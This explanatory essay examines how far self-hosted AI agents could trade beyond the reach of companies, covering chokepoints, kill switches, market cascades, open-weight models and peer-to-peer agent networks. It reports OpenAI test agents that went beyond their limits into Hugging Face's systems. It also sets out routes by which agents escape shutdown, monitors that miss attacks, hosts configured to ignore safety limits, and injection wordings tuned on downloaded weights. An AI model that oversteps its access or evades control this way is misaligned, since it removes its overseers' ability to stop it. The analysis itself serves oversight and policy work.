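# Self-hosted AI agents beyond commercial control: how much commerce they could carry, and whether it would matter in a cascade

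## What it means for an agent to be out of reach

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching a website, sending a message or paying for something. The person who uses an agent usually rents the model from a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. At each step, the agent sends a request over the internet to the company's computers, which work out what to do next and send back the answer, so the agent can't continue if the company stops responding.

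Some developers publish their models' parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model and run a copy. A self-hosted agent is one whose program and model both run on hardware its operator controls. A program on a laptop that calls a rented model doesn't count, because the company running the model can cut it off. A self-hosted agent can exchange messages directly with other agents and pay them over a public blockchain, a payment record that no single company runs. No AI company, cloud provider or registry can switch off this arrangement.

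Every agent is within somebody's reach, so the answers to two questions depend on what "out of reach" means. The first is how much commerce self-hosted agents could carry on beyond commercial control. The second is whether it would matter, if a crisis broke out in markets where agents trade, that some of them would not stop.

### One purchase, layer by layer

Suppose a bookseller's agent needs two hundred catalogue entries translated into Portuguese. It finds another agent, owned by a stranger abroad, that will do it for two dollars. The purchase relies on five layers. Each agent needs a model to decide what to do and a machine to run on. The two agents also need a messaging channel, to agree on the price and hand over the text, and a way to pay. These four layers depend on a fifth, the physical infrastructure of electricity, cables and chips. A commercial chokepoint is a company at any of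 these layers that can stop an agent by refusing service.

The clearest case of a refusal at the model layer began on Friday 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time to suspend access by any foreign national to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A source familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day.

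If the bookseller's agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have stopped that Friday evening along with every other agent on the model, regardless of what its owner had done. A refusal at this layer can therefore be very fast and indiscriminate. But Anthropic's other models kept running, and so did its competitors', so a bookseller whose software could switch models might have been back at work within minutes. Stopping the agents themselves would take a refusal from every provider they could switch to. Providers can also act more precisely by closing a single customer's account.

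None of this affects an agent that runs on a self-hosted model. The weights are a file on the operator's disk, and a developer who regrets publishing them can take down the download page but cannot recall the copies. Within days of the withdrawal, Blockchain Commons, an organisation that campaigns for people to hold their own digital keys, advised: "Own the model. Own the hardware. Own the keys." That advice assumes that a model people can own is good enough for the work.

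An agent also depends on the machine it runs on. If it runs on a rented server, the cloud company can close that customer's account without affecting others. If it runs on a computer at home, anyone who can reach the plug can stop it. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows why the location of the weights matters. Agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their limits and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but their own model ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, observes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that somebody could have unplugged the computers if all else had failed. He calls the agents rogue but not sovereign,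 since they had not copied their weights anywhere else.

Noticing the problem was the slow part of OpenAI's response. An internal team saw early signs in late May, nearly two months before anyone stopped the runs. The company now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it wants shutdown in severe cases to become automatic. If the same agents had been running on a stranger's hardware, OpenAI could not have paused them, even if it had noticed just as much.

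Messaging is simpler. If the two agents met through an online marketplace or a chat service, its operator can remove one of them in moments or bar agents altogether. If they already have each other's addresses and connect directly, there is no operator between them. Either agent can still refuse to deal with the other, but that ends only that one conversation.

### Who can refuse two dollars

A bank or card company can stop an agent from paying with ordinary money. Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that people must generally hold and move ordinary currency through institutions that can identify their customers, halt a payment or freeze an account. These institutions can act against a single customer.

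A public blockchain is a list of transactions, and many computers around the world each keep a full copy of it. It is permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol can submit a transaction without an account or approval. On many chains, the computers that check new transactions and take turns adding them to the list, in batches called blocks, are called validators, and they earn fees for the work. Money on the chain is held at an address, and each address has a matching private key, which is a long secret number. Whoever holds the key can sign a transaction that moves the money, and the validators check the signature without identifying the signer. A wallet is the software or device that keeps the key and signs transactions. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. It can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met, and once it is in place, even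 its creator generally cannot change it.

The key therefore replaces the identified customer that a bank would require, and software can hold a key as easily as a person can. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) counts this among the existing building blocks for agents that support themselves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) considers it a poor fit for agents, because whoever holds the key has unilateral control, and recommends wallets with spending caps and emergency revocation. These controls can be effective, but the operator of a self-hosted agent decides whether to add them.

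If the bookseller's agent pays its two dollars this way, no single validator can stop the payment, because the next validator can include it in a block if the first leaves it out. Marino and Juels write that nobody can halt such transactions without gaining control of most of the network. They also list the places where control survives. Exchanges, which turn crypto into ordinary money, can turn customers away, and so can companies that keep customers' keys for them. An agent that wants to pay in dollars will probably use a stablecoin, a token whose issuer tries to hold its value equal to a currency's. Many issuers can freeze the tokens at a chosen address, so a company may still be able to stop a payment on a public blockchain.

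There is reason to doubt that a crypto wallet makes an agent independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls what a wallet provides automation. The agent can pay without a human approving each transaction, but its operator, or the company that rents out its model or server, can still shut it down. A chokepoint at any of the five layers is enough to stop an agent, so one beyond the reach of companies has to avoid them at every layer. It can hardly do so at the bottom layer, since a self-hosted agent still draws power and sends data over somebody's network. However, a power company or internet provider would cut off the whole household, usually without knowing that an agent was running there.

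### What company kill switches reach

Several companies sell or operate what they call kill switches for agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) surveys them and notes that no single red button exists. The existing switches work by withholding something the agent needs. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the manual for one such product, describes a gateway between a firm's agents and the models they call. The firm registers each agent and gives it an identity. When an administrator quarantines an agent, the gateway blocks that identity, and the administrator can undo the block just as quickly. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, also has a manual switch. Administrators disable the agent's record and the application and login server linked to it, and the agent can then no longer get new access tokens, the digital passes that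 let it into other systems.

These switches can stop one agent and leave the others working, which Anthropic could not do in June. Axios quotes MuleSoft as promising that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", and that may well be true of an agent that needs MuleSoft's gateway to reach its model. But the switches work only on agents that a firm has enrolled, and the stranger's translating agent was never registered with anyone.

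A switch also doesn't help until someone decides to use it. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks all ten times and missed half of the 40 all ten times.

Legislators have so far looked to the same places. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require companies to keep the ability to suspend a single account, cut off users or shut a model down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a serious incident. The bill covers firms that offer a very expensive AI system to others through a hosted service or similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. The bookseller and the stranger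 fall far below the revenue threshold. The Secretary could revise the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make their weights available, so the bill could later cover open-weight models. But the duty would still fall on a company, and a company cannot stop inference (the running of a model) on a machine it doesn't control.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested AI chips that work only with a valid licence. This would put a chokepoint inside the self-hosted machine itself, at least for new chips. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against tampering and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

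In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the AI system in roughly eighty percent of them. Where a stop was possible in principle but absent, the technical means were mostly missing for agents, while legal authority was mostly missing for economic and informational harms. Two language models classified the incidents, and the incidents cover AI of every kind, so the percentage is not an estimate for self-hosted agents. Perez's diagnosis is more useful here than the percentage. Many actors share control over an agent, and stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

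### Cascades and circuit breakers

None of this matters much for a two-dollar translation. It could matter in a cascade, a chain of failures in which one participant's reaction triggers another's through prices, unpaid debts or copied behaviour.

Suppose a token trades at $100 and three agents have borrowed money against it. Their loans require the first to sell if the price falls below $95, the second below $92 and the third below $88, and each sale lowers the price by another $4. Bad news lowers the price to $94. The first agent sells, which lowers it to $90. The second then has to sell, which lowers it to $86, and the third sale lowers it to $82. The agents' sales, all made on terms their owners had agreed to, have turned a $6 fall into an $18 one.

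Stock exchanges guard against this with circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices fall too far too fast. A pause at $90, before the second sale goes through, would give buyers time to turn up and the second agent's owner time to repay the loan. The pause works because every order passes through the exchange's computers and the exchange has the authority to hold orders back. If the three agents trade through a smart contract instead, nobody may be able to pause trading unless the contract's author wrote a pause into the code. And if the token trades in both places, holders can still sell it through the contract while the exchange is halted.

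Cutting off the agents is another, clumsier way to slow a cascade. If the second agent ran on a rented model, its provider could stop it from selling, but the loan would still be owed, and the lender might sell the token instead. A refusal of service as sudden and widespread as the one in June could even start a cascade if enough agents stopped working while they owed each other money.

### The remainder

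The remainder is whatever activity continues after companies have used every commercial chokepoint: model providers and clouds have closed accounts, registries have struck off names, and stablecoin issuers have frozen what they can. Any estimate of the remainder needs a unit, because its size can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in agents, transactions or money. A thousand hobbyists' agents selling each other translations would account for many agents but very little money, while a single trading bot could account for a large sum. The remainder also includes things that agents leave behind. Marino and Juels give the example of an agent that sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which could continue to defraud people after the agent has gone.

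By definition, companies cannot halt the remainder by refusing service, but others usually can. A self-hosted agent ordinarily has an owner who can switch it off, and who lives in a country where courts can order the shutdown and police can seize the machine. In Hyperdimensional, Ball predicts agents that pay for their own computing and whose weights are not stored in any single place, which would leave no owner to order and no single machine to switch off. Running a model on one's own computer doesn't produce that kind of agent.

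Even a program running on a blockchain has been stopped before. In 2016 a thief was draining The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) recounts that halting the contract took a contested hard fork, a change of rules for the entire network. About a month after the theft, enough participants adopted the new rules for the rescue to work, while others carried on with the old chain. By comparison, Anthropic switched off two models in an evening. When companies have done all they can, the remaining ways to stop an agent, such as court orders, police searches and votes among the people who run a network, tend to take days or weeks, while a cascade among trading programs could be over in minutes.

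## Running a capable model on one's own hardware

If every AI company refuses to serve the stranger's translating agent, it can keep working only by running its model on the stranger's own machine. The model's weights are easy to get, but the machine needs enough memory to hold them, and the price of that memory depends on how good the model has to be.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

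Developers usually publish weights through a download site. The largest, Hugging Face, holds more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's own figures. A downloaded model is an ordinary file, and the program that runs it needs no password or connection to the site or the developer. The owner can copy the file and share it. They can also compress it or train it further, which produces a version that no longer matches the original.

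To recall a model, its developer would have to find every copy and persuade or compel each owner to delete it. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and within a month Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models, counted 410,100 downloads. Many were probably repeats, because automated systems often fetch the same file again, but a single surviving copy is enough to make more. A licence can forbid certain uses, and a court can enforce it against a company it can identify, but the model still runs for anyone who ignores the licence.

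Download sites do control new copies and updates. If Hugging Face removed GLM-5.3, new users would have to get it from another site or from someone who already had it, and might not be able to tell whether someone had tampered with it. Existing users would miss any corrected version. They may also need new software to run newer models. Local Model Watch's *koboldcpp v1.126公開* (2026) reports that koboldcpp, a program for running models at home, added support for the new Qwen4-35B-A3B only in its latest version.

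If an operator were cut off from all of this, their model would slowly fall behind. That might matter over a year, but it wouldn't stop an agent from working during a crisis that lasts an afternoon.

### How much memory a model needs

A model produces text one token at a time. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The computer reads the model's parameters again for each token, so it has to keep them in fast memory. Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number, and a byte is 8 bits, which gives a simple rule:

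bytes ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8, plus working memory

By this rule, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits, more than any gaming graphics card holds. Operators therefore use quantisation, which rounds the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. Suppose the parameters in a small group all lie between −0.8 and 0.7. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, so the program can divide the range into steps of 0.1 and store 0.2371 as 0.2. It also has to store each group's step size. If a group has 32 parameters and the step size takes 16 bits, this adds half a bit per parameter. The 30-billion-parameter model then takes 15 GB by the simple rule, or about 17 GB including the step sizes. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, but at 4 bits the loss is usually small enough that people accept it.

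Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the computer doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. A model with 48 layers that keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs about 0.2 megabytes a token for these results, or 6 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens and 20 GB for one of 100,000. An agent's text grows quickly because it includes every web page and message the agent has read. With this model, the stranger's agent would need about 23 GB for a short job and 37 GB for a long one.

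A hobbyist can run a capable model on their own hardware. In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026) describes buying two used Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards in 2024 for £1,500, which gave him 48 GB of graphics memory. He now uses them to run the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.8 27B at more than 50 tokens a second. If the bookseller's two hundred catalogue entries average 150 words each, translating them would produce about 40,000 tokens, which his machine could write in under a quarter of an hour.

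Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The name Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, means that the model has 35 billion parameters in total, with about 3 billion active at a time. This makes the model faster, but it still needs memory for all 35 billion because the next token may use different ones.

The leading open models are much larger. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) called it the world's largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1,400 GB, though the real file would probably be larger. The same calculation gives 500 GB for the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, but Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* puts its size at about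 594 GB, and a version for Apple computers took 658 GB. If K3 exceeds its calculated size by a similar proportion, it needs between 1,700 and 1,800 GB, not counting working memory, which would fill more than seventy of Hegghammer's graphics cards.

Some desktop computers have much more memory than a graphics card. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that a developer had run Kimi K2 Thinking at about 15 tokens a second on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. Kimi K3 would need four such machines, and at the same speed the bookseller's catalogue would take about 45 minutes. Hegghammer estimates that a private setup able to run K3 or GLM-5.3 would cost £30,000 to £40,000. A small business could afford that, but few people would spend it to sell two-dollar translations. It is also unclear whether an agent could earn back even its running costs.

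### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, compared with about three months in its estimate the previous October. The four-month lag corresponded to eight points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap narrows when a strong open model comes out and widens with the next closed one, and by 1 September it was down to five points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

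These figures are for very large models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reported in April that the three highest-scoring open models each had at least a trillion parameters. The four-month lag therefore applies to people who can spend tens of thousands of pounds on hardware or are willing to rent it.

The lag is longer on a single graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a top gaming card, then under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. In a newer comparison by Mozilla, using Artificial Analysis's index, the best model that could run on one server in September 2026 scored 10 points below the top, and the best on one graphics processor scored 23 below. Those points can't be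 reliably converted into months, but the difference between hardware tiers was much larger than the three points between the best open model and the best closed one.

Hegghammer considers Qwen 3.8 27B stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025, and thinks it could do about 70 percent of the tasks he uses agents for. He often can't tell in advance whether it can handle a task, so he hesitates to use it for important work under time pressure. This is one person's impression, but I expect the same uncertainty to trouble anyone who lets an agent spend money unsupervised.

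Agents need to carry out long series of actions, and the gap on tests of this ability varies widely. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. On FrontierSWE, a test of real software-engineering tasks, K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. K3 was ahead on some other tests, including BrowseComp, a test of web research. Mozilla cautions that vendors ran most of these tests themselves. In DeepSWE, another software-engineering test, every model ran in the same agent program. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 percent of the tasks and that Fable 5 solved more.

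The gap was wider in professional knowledge work. Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points in GDPval-AA v2, which means it would win about 63 of every 100 comparisons. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading open model, had even more trouble with very long texts. When testers hid several facts in a text of a million tokens, it scored 41 percent at retrieving them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent. An agent that works for days accumulates text of that kind, though it can reduce the problem by summarising old material.

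Government testers found a similar pattern in cyber skills. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026. It performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. Earlier open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in cyber skills at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By 16 October GLM-5.3 had taken the lead among open models, and *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, puts it 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

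How much this matters depends on the work. A catalogue translation has to meet a fixed standard, and a model that met it last year still meets it. Hegghammer thinks the best closed models are already more capable than most people need for daily tasks. But an agent that competes with others, for example to buy an underpriced token first, can lose business when its rivals get a better model, even if its own hasn't changed. Self-hosted agents should therefore find it easier to sell routine services than to beat agents running the newest closed models at tasks that require judgement.

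### Open weights on other people's servers

Most evidence that people use open models is weak evidence of self-hosting, because publishing weights also lets other companies run a model and sell access to it. Krywko (2026) recounts in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once other companies had the weights, they could serve customers that Moonshot couldn't.

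OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models run by many different companies. In August 2026 eight of its ten most-used models by token volume had open weights, according to Mozilla, and DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests after Google had led for 51 weeks. But these models ran on companies' servers, so customers were still renting them. A customer who loses access to one server company can move to another that offers the same model, which isn't possible with a closed model available from a single provider. Each of those companies can still refuse a customer, however, and so can OpenRouter. In August the payment company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which would bring the routing of requests and a way of paying for them under one owner.

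Hegghammer owns two graphics cards, but for almost everything he now uses a DeepSeek model on a company's servers. The large open models he can rent cost a tenth to a twentieth as much as the leading closed ones, and they are much stronger than anything he can run at home. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Moonshot's price for Kimi K3 as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, the bookseller's translation would cost about 72 cents, plus the cost of whatever the model writes while working out its answer. People who run their own models usually need a reason other than saving money, such as privacy or a wish to be out of a company's reach.

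A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. Open models made it into finished products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, attributes this gap to the tools rather than the models. The respondents' answers partly support that explanation. Only 17 percent complained about the quality of the models, while 27 percent named the cost of computing, 24 percent maintenance and 23 percent the difficulty of deployment. The last three problems are worse for people who run the model themselves. However, the survey's figure for open models includes developers who rent them, so it does not measure how many host their own.

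Private use at home is largely unmeasured. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that OpenRouter's data leave out models running on people's own machines. Small models are designed for that use, so the data probably understate their use most.

Download counts are another measure, but they have the opposite problem. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese report on Hugging Face's figures, says that models with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads among models of known size, and models with over 100 billion account for about 1 percent. Most of the small ones are probably components for jobs such as sorting or searching text, and could not run a useful agent. Download counts also don't show whether a model ended up on a laptop or in a data centre, or whether anyone ran it.

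### A scan for exposed models

The best direct evidence comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, working with Censys, a company that scans the internet. The study looked at Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but the machine's owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. The researchers scanned for machines opened this way and recorded the information each one returned about its models.

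Over 293 days, researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 distinct hosts, or reachable machines, in 130 countries. Most hosts came and went, and 36 percent appeared only once. A core of about 23,000, or 13 percent, appeared more than a hundred times each and accounted for 76 percent of all observations. Of all the hosts, about 5,000 combined high capability with an average uptime of 87 percent. The larger totals may include some machines more than once, since home internet connections often change address.

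Classified by type of network, 56 percent of the exposed hosts were on fixed telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers. When the researchers grouped the same hosts by kind of infrastructure, the largest cloud companies had 32 percent and telecom or residential networks had another 32 percent. They could not classify 16 to 19 percent. Small rented servers tended to stay online, while home machines held more models but ran them less regularly. At least 32 percent of the hosts therefore depended on a company that could close the account, so their models were open-weight but not self-hosted in the sense used here.

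Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26 percent of hosts, followed closely by 1 to 7 billion. Of all the quantised or full-size versions the researchers saw, 72 percent used 4 bits per parameter and 19 percent used 16. By the memory rule, a model of 8 to 14 billion parameters needs 4 to 7 GB at 4 bits, so many gaming computers could run one. These models are much smaller than the 27-billion-parameter one that Hegghammer hesitates to trust with important work.

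Just over 48 percent of hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to produce requests that other software can carry out, such as running code or fetching a web page. The figure is better read as the share of hosts that could serve an agent, because the hosts reported only which functions they support, and a model can support tool calling without being connected to any tools. SentinelLABS takes the figure as evidence that the hosts are set up to act, and considers this the most serious risk because a stranger who reaches such a machine might be able to use whatever it connects to.

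The researchers also found at least 201 hosts whose standard instructions told the model to ignore its safety limits. They could see only the instructions that hosts revealed, so the true number is probably higher.

None of this gives a count of agents. An exposed host might serve dozens of agents, a student's chatbot, a company's internal search or nothing at all. Some of the agents might belong to strangers, since SentinelLABS warns that anyone who finds an open host can use it for free while its owner pays for the electricity. An agent that did this would avoid every AI company's chokepoint, but it wouldn't be self-hosted, and the machine's owner could cut it off by changing the setting back.

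The scan doesn't give an upper limit on self-hosting either. It covered only Ollama, and people can run models with koboldcpp and many other programs. It also found only machines that accept requests from anyone. If an agent's program and model run on the same machine, the model doesn't need to be open to outside requests. The agent can still search the web, send messages and submit payments through outgoing connections, as a browser does. Someone who wants to keep an agent out of reach has good reason to set it up this way, so the agents that matter most for the remainder are probably among the hardest to find by scanning.

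### The same flaw in many copies

The scattered machines ran similar models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three families whether SentinelLABS ranked them by observations, hosts or days online. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48 percent of hosts. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that the 200 most popular models, 0.01 percent of those on the site, accounted for 49.6 percent of downloads. Developers have built more than 170,000 other models on the Qwen family, according to 凤凰网, so even a model with an unfamiliar name may share its origins with thousands of others.

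SentinelLABS worries that a flaw in how a common model handles certain sequences of tokens could affect a large share of these machines at once. Open weights also make such a flaw easier to exploit. Someone who wants to trick the stranger's agent into paying a false invoice, and knows which model it uses, can download that model and privately test thousands of wordings before sending the one that works. The same wording may then work on other agents that use the model, though this also depends on each agent's instructions and spending limits.

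Shared models could matter in a cascade for the same reason. In the earlier example, three agents sold a token one after another because their loans had different terms. If all three ran the same model and read the same false report, they might all decide to sell at once, even with no loan forcing them to. Diversity gives some protection, and hosts in the scan most commonly kept two or three models. However, 52 percent of the hosts with more than one model family had the same pair, Llama and Qwen2. Agents on rented models share this weakness, since many depend on the same few companies.

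Self-hosting slows the repair of a flawed model. A company that rents out a model can correct it for all its customers at once, or withdraw it, but a developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. Attackers may exploit a flaw before people install the fix, at least when the flaw is in ordinary software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack users who hadn't yet received them. It produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can send an update to nearly everyone who uses the browser, but nobody has a list of the people who run a copy of an open model such as Qwen.

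## Finding and messaging other agents without a registry

Because there is no list of the people who run open models at home, their agents also have trouble finding each other. An online marketplace would normally introduce the bookseller's agent to the stranger's. It would let the buyer search for sellers, carry messages between them, and keep the records of identity and past sales that help a buyer decide whom to trust. Agents can find and message each other without such a company, but they don't yet have a good substitute for its judgement of who is trustworthy.

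### One message over Nostr

Nostr is an open protocol for publishing signed messages, which people mostly use as a social network. Anyone can run one of its servers, which are called relays. A new user's program generates a private key, like the one in a crypto wallet, and a matching public key, so the user doesn't have to sign up. The public key serves as the user's name, and other people use it to check the user's signatures.

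Suppose the bookseller's agent wants to advertise its translation job. *How Nostr Works*, a guide to the protocol, describes the steps. The agent writes a short message containing its public key, the time, a number for the type of message, and the request. It computes a hash of the message, which changes if anyone alters the text, and signs the hash with its private key. It then sends everything to several relays, which each check the signature and store the message. The stranger's agent has asked one of these relays for all new messages of this type, so that relay forwards the message. The stranger's agent checks the signature again, so a relay can't forge a message, although it can withhold one.

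Nostr already has message types for this sort of trade. The *Data Vending Machine* specification reserves the numbers 5000 to 5999 for job requests and 6000 to 6999 for results. Any provider can answer a request, so the bookseller's agent doesn't need to know beforehand that the stranger exists.

The two agents can then negotiate in private. The stranger's agent publishes a list of the relays where it collects its messages. The bookseller's agent encrypts an offer so that only the stranger's key can open it, wraps it in a second message signed with a throwaway key, and sends it to those relays. As OpenSats' *Private DMs* explains, the relays can't tell who sent the offer, and the wrapping also hides its real timestamp.

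If a relay blocks an agent, it can move to another relay. But two users can communicate only if they share at least one relay, as *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) points out, so each needs the other's relay list. A Japanese developer's post, *特定の目的に特化したNostrリレー*, names only three relays known to its author that specialise in collecting these lists. If all three shut down, strangers would find it harder to make contact, but agents that already had each other's lists could keep communicating. OpenSats' *Outbox model* describes a partial remedy, in which a user's program also sends the list to every relay where it publishes a message.

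Relays cost money to run, and *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2025) reports that this is partly why some are unreliable. Some relays charge a small fee to keep out fake accounts. An open job market would probably need something similar, because a program can post ten thousand worthless requests almost as easily as one.

When an agent's key is also its name, anyone who steals the key can pass for the agent. In 2024 Nostr's developers were still discussing how a user could replace a stolen key. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes that an agent publish a hash of its next public key in advance. If a thief gets the current key, the agent reveals the next one, and others can check it against the hash. The design also covers finding agents, delegating work and paying, but it is a proposal and doesn't show that agents trade this way.

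### One message over a direct connection

Agents can also connect to each other without storing their messages on a server. One common tool for this is libp2p, networking software that grew out of the file-sharing network IPFS. An agent's identifier comes from its public key here too.

A newly started agent doesn't have the addresses of other participants, so its software comes with the addresses of a few computers called bootstrap nodes. The agent connects to one of these computers, which stay online for this purpose, and receives the addresses of other participants.

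The bookseller's agent finds the stranger's agent through a distributed hash table, an address book that the participants divide among themselves. The usual design, Kademlia, compares two identifiers bit by bit, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and treats the result as a distance. Suppose the stranger's identifier is 1011. A participant with the identifier 0010 is at distance 1001, or 9 in ordinary numbers, while one with 1010 is at distance 0001, or 1. The bookseller's agent asks the closest participants it knows for closer ones, and repeats this until it reaches some that have the stranger's current address. Each round typically at least halves the distance, so a search among a million participants takes about 20 rounds at most.

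This works if the bookseller's agent already has the stranger's identifier. If it doesn't, it can find a translator by looking up the hash of a label such as "translation-en-pt", under which translating agents have listed themselves. The labels must match exactly, so the search would miss an agent listed under "portuguese-translator".

The next obstacle is the home router, which discards incoming connections that none of the home's devices initiated. Those devices usually share one public address. The stranger's agent therefore keeps an outgoing connection open to a relay, here another participant with a public address. The bookseller's agent contacts it through the relay, and the two agree to connect to each other at the same moment. Each router then handles the connection as one that started inside the home and lets the replies through. This technique, called hole punching, sometimes fails,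 and the agents then have to keep using the relay, which may limit how much data they can send. Each agent also proves that it holds the private key behind its identifier, and they encrypt the conversation so that the relay can't read it.

Blocking the bootstrap nodes would keep out newcomers that have no other address to try, but it wouldn't disconnect agents that are already in contact. A subtler attack uses fake identities. Keys are easy to generate, so an attacker can keep making them until several land very close to the stranger's identifier. The bookseller's agent would then query the attacker's machines for the stranger's address, and they could reply that they don't have it. Searching by several routes makes this attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

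There is no good measurement of how many AI agents use either network. A public key doesn't show whether its owner is a person or a program, Nostr hides its private messages by design, and direct connections leave no public record. The nearest figure is for oracles, simpler programs that publish signed facts for financial contracts to act on. *On-Chain Archaeology of Bitcoin Oracles* (2026) searched Nostr for oracle messages and found 219, including 167 announcements, of which 95 were tests or demonstrations. The search covered only one older message format, so it may have missed other automated activity.

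### Agent cards and a registry on a blockchain

Most companies that want their agents to work with other agents can use ordinary web hosts, and Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol for them in 2025. Each agent using the protocol has an agent card, a file that lists its skills and the address for sending it work. The card usually sits at a standard location on a web domain, so a buyer who knows the domain can fetch it. A familiar domain also gives the buyer some idea of who is responsible for the agent. Companies in the domain industry hope to build on this, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes their competing proposals for agent identity. But a domain company or web host can take the card offline, and the protocol doesn't establish whether an agent is honest.

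ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, is meant to fill both gaps. Its first registry opened on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent by paying the blockchain's transaction fee. Registration creates a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. The standard also covers ratings and independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working registry for the checks by mid-May.

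A web host can't delete a blockchain entry, but whatever the entry points to may disappear. On Base, 27 percent of entries pointed to a file on an ordinary web server. On BNB Smart Chain, 81 percent kept the file in the entry itself, though a buyer would still need a working address to reach the agent.

Most registered agents don't appear to offer anything. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations up to 13 May. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. That comes to roughly 12,000 agents, and declaring a service doesn't mean it works. The descriptions would not help a buyer much, since about 99,000 usable ones contained only 14,530 different texts.

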